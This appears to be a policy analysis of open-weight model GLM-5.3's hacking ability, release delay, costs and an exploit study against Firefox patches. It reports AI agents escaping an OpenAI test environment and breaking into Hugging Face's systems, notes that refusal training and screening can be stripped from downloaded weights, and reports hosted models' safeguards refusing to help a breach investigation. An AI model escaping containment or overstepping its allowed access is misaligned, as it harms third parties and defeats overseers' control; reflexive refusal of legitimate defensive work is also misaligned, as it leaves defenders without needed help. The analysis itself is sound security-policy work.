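Open-weight models are also cheap to use. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running costs at about half those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI compared costs on its own tests, using each developer's advertised prices:

| Model | One full run on a simulated network |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
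| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

With $1,000, someone could make 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A weaker model that costs a fortieth as much can be the better choice for an attacker who only needs to succeed once, provided it is capable of every step in the task.

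Owning the hardware is harder. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes of memory as the minimum for running the model, while a top gaming card has about 32. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so that minimum allows only 2.3 bits per parameter and must refer to a heavily compressed version, which may perform worse than the original.

Smaller models catch up later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that holds for hacking, which Epoch AI did not test separately, a gaming computer could run something like Mythos Preview by about April 2027. That would be faster than the couple of years Toner allowed for a capability to move from a large cluster to a gaming chip. Attackers don't have to wait for this, because they can easily rent a server for a day. But misuse on a home computer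 would be harder to stop, because nobody can monitor it, while a server's owner can at least close an attacker's account.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published two months earlier, and improved it only through further post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledges in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected, especially its ability to exploit flaws.

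This result complicates efforts to control access to the next model. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a well-funded group could in principle have trained them further in the same direction without waiting for Z.ai to give permission or release GLM-5.3.

Z.ai said it would publish the new weights in two weeks, after testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that the aim was to limit the model's usefulness for attacks while keeping its value for defence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

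The delay applied mainly to the weights. All subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, 杨 reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists that plan at $18 to $168 a month. Axios and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) instead describe a release limited to trusted security partners. Both accounts could be true if the partners received a less restricted version, as in OpenAI's programme, but Z.ai's subscribers evidently did not have to wait for the security review.

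Sources also disagree on the exact length of the delay. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) and KIberblick both date the release of the weights to 28 August, 14 days after the announcement and 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, which would shorten those intervals to 11 and 140 days. The later date is more likely, since IT之家 reported on 29 August that Z.ai had published the weights the evening before. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, was already available by 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

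The licence lets almost anyone use, alter and sell GLM-5.3, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model as a service to others. This rule might make a large cloud provider more careful about its customers, but it imposes no requirement on a criminal who downloads the files.

### Had an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

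Z.ai's own results support two quite different answers to how soon open-weight models catch up. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real software, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can exploit them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
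| ExploitGym, tasks solved with the longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the scores in the Claude column to Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. The scores probably do reflect what Mythos 5 can do, because they are much higher than those of Opus 4.8, which normally takes over when Fable 5 gets a request about hacking.

GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym in a single run, a difference of about 11 of 1,507 tasks. Two equally good models would often differ by more than that by chance. Both may also be close to the highest achievable score, in which case the test could not distinguish between them. Z.ai had good grounds to say that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities, but not that it was better.

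Mythos 5 was far ahead of GLM-5.3 on exploitation, but its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, was closer. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. CAISI and Z.ai used different set-ups, and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.ai did, so CAISI might have given GLM-5.3 about 51%. That would still be within about 6 points of Mythos Preview and well above GPT-5.5, at 40.7%.

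Epoch AI's index suggests a wider gap of six to seven months. If that lag is measured from the release of GLM-5.3, the model matched the best closed models of late January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Measuring from mid-October, when the estimate was published, would move that date to between mid-March and mid-April, close to the announcement of Mythos Preview. The first reading is more natural because estimates of the lag normally compare release dates. The index is also a better measure of overall hacking ability, since it combines many tests, none chosen by Z.ai.

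GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, where older models were already strong, and come close on one test of exploiting them, but it had probably not caught up overall. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the usual six to seven months, one would match it between early October and early November 2026. But Epoch AI had judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models. If open-weight models instead stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level in May or June 2027. Both dates are uncertain, because Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months and another developer could do the same.

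### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training remains in the weights, and one honest user, GrizzlyBear5678, complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that GLM-5.3's caution sometimes made it impossible to get anything done. But AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

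The two-week delay was more useful for finding flaws. By the time of the announcement, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. More than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is enough to scan a lot of code, and a browser maker that updates weekly could release two rounds of fixes in that time. It is far too short to fix most other software, since the large firms in Glasswing typically took about 110 days to repair a reported flaw.

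Defenders had 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, much longer than Z.ai's own delay. A large firm working at the typical pace would have repaired a flaw reported by about 10 May before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Most of the organisations in Glasswing joined in June, so many of the flaws they found would still have been unrepaired.

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the hosted model, apparently without giving a safety reason for the gap. Z.ai's delay was therefore barely longer than an ordinary gap between the hosted and open-weight releases of a Chinese model. But it set a precedent, as GPT-2's release had, for developers of open-weight models to test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The value of that precedent depends on whether Z.ai would have withheld the weights if the tests had found such abilities.

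### Attacking Firefox during the patch gap

Epoch AI soon tested what an attacker could do with the published weights. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) looked at the patch gap in Firefox. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to build an attack that would read a file from the computer of somebody who only opened a web page. It succeeded against all six versions, once in 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

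The $1,000 doesn't include setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the model. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but an actual beginner would also have to pay for that preparation or get it from somebody else. A criminal group that already had the setup could attack each new version for about $1,000.

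The six successes were not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Similar attempts against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, though a better set-up or a stronger model might have succeeded. An attacker would also have to lure people to the page and avoid detection, which the experiment did not test.

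Closed models could already do some of this. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. GLM-5.3's result doesn't show that it is the better attacker, because Anthropic counted individual repairs, whereas Ament and colleagues counted whole versions of Firefox. Each version may contain many repairs, and a model needs only one usable flaw to succeed.

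GLM-5.3 was dangerous here without matching Mythos Preview, so the lag between the two models is a poor guide to how long Firefox users were safe. The most direct protection is to shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they can ship them, then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but a week is still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had.

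### The flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform for developing software. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes these events and cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

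The wave of disclosures came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, but little besides the timing connects them. Lambert attributes none of the flaws to a particular model. A disclosure also usually means somebody reported the flaw to the software's maker, as defenders do. Closed models are at least as plausible a cause, because Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws since spring and Anthropic's public model could search source code starting in September.

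Evidence of actual attacks with open models is thin too. In August, Axios reported that, according to the security company Dream, somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. To connect the October flaws to open-weight models, investigators would need the attackers' own records, or statements from the people who found the flaws about which model they used. Attackers who run a model privately leave no records with its developer, so the lack of evidence is not strong proof that they didn't use one.

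Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. He thought prominent people had exaggerated the danger, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it would be an "actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos.

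After October, Lambert largely stood by this argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He regretted the word "fine", because the software industry faced an expensive and difficult change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. He pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox attack was only one of several steps a criminal would need, and that people are good at muddling through.

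His argument assumes that GLM-5.3 in late August was equivalent to Mythos Preview in April, but Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was weaker. Defenders had also spent almost five months repairing flaws that an April release would have exposed all at once. The calm in September is reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions about GLM-5.3, but it can't show that restricting Mythos Preview was unnecessary, because the restriction may have contributed to it.

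### Irreversible release and a breach at Hugging Face

AISI objects to publishing the weights of highly cyber-capable models mainly because nobody can undo it. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main version of GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and the Flash version about 441,000 times, according to noze. Z.ai could not have recalled those copies if it had discovered a serious problem.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models. A few weeks earlier, in July, agents running OpenAI's own models escaped from their test environment during an OpenAI test on ExploitGym and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights.

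Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the safeguards on the leading American models stopped those models from helping. This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block a defender when it urgently needs help. A defender's questions about a real attack look much like an attacker's, and a company in the middle of a breach may not have days to apply for fewer restrictions. A downloaded model also lets the victim keep sensitive records on its own machines.

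The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that followed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said systems able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated. He argued that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

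Delangue's company benefits from the spread of open models, and one investigation by a technology company is weak evidence about hospitals. Hugging Face's experience also does not support publishing the newest models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation despite being four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Defenders could still use open models this way if developers waited some months before releasing the weights of their most capable models, as long as older models remained free to download and companies had learned to use them before being attacked.
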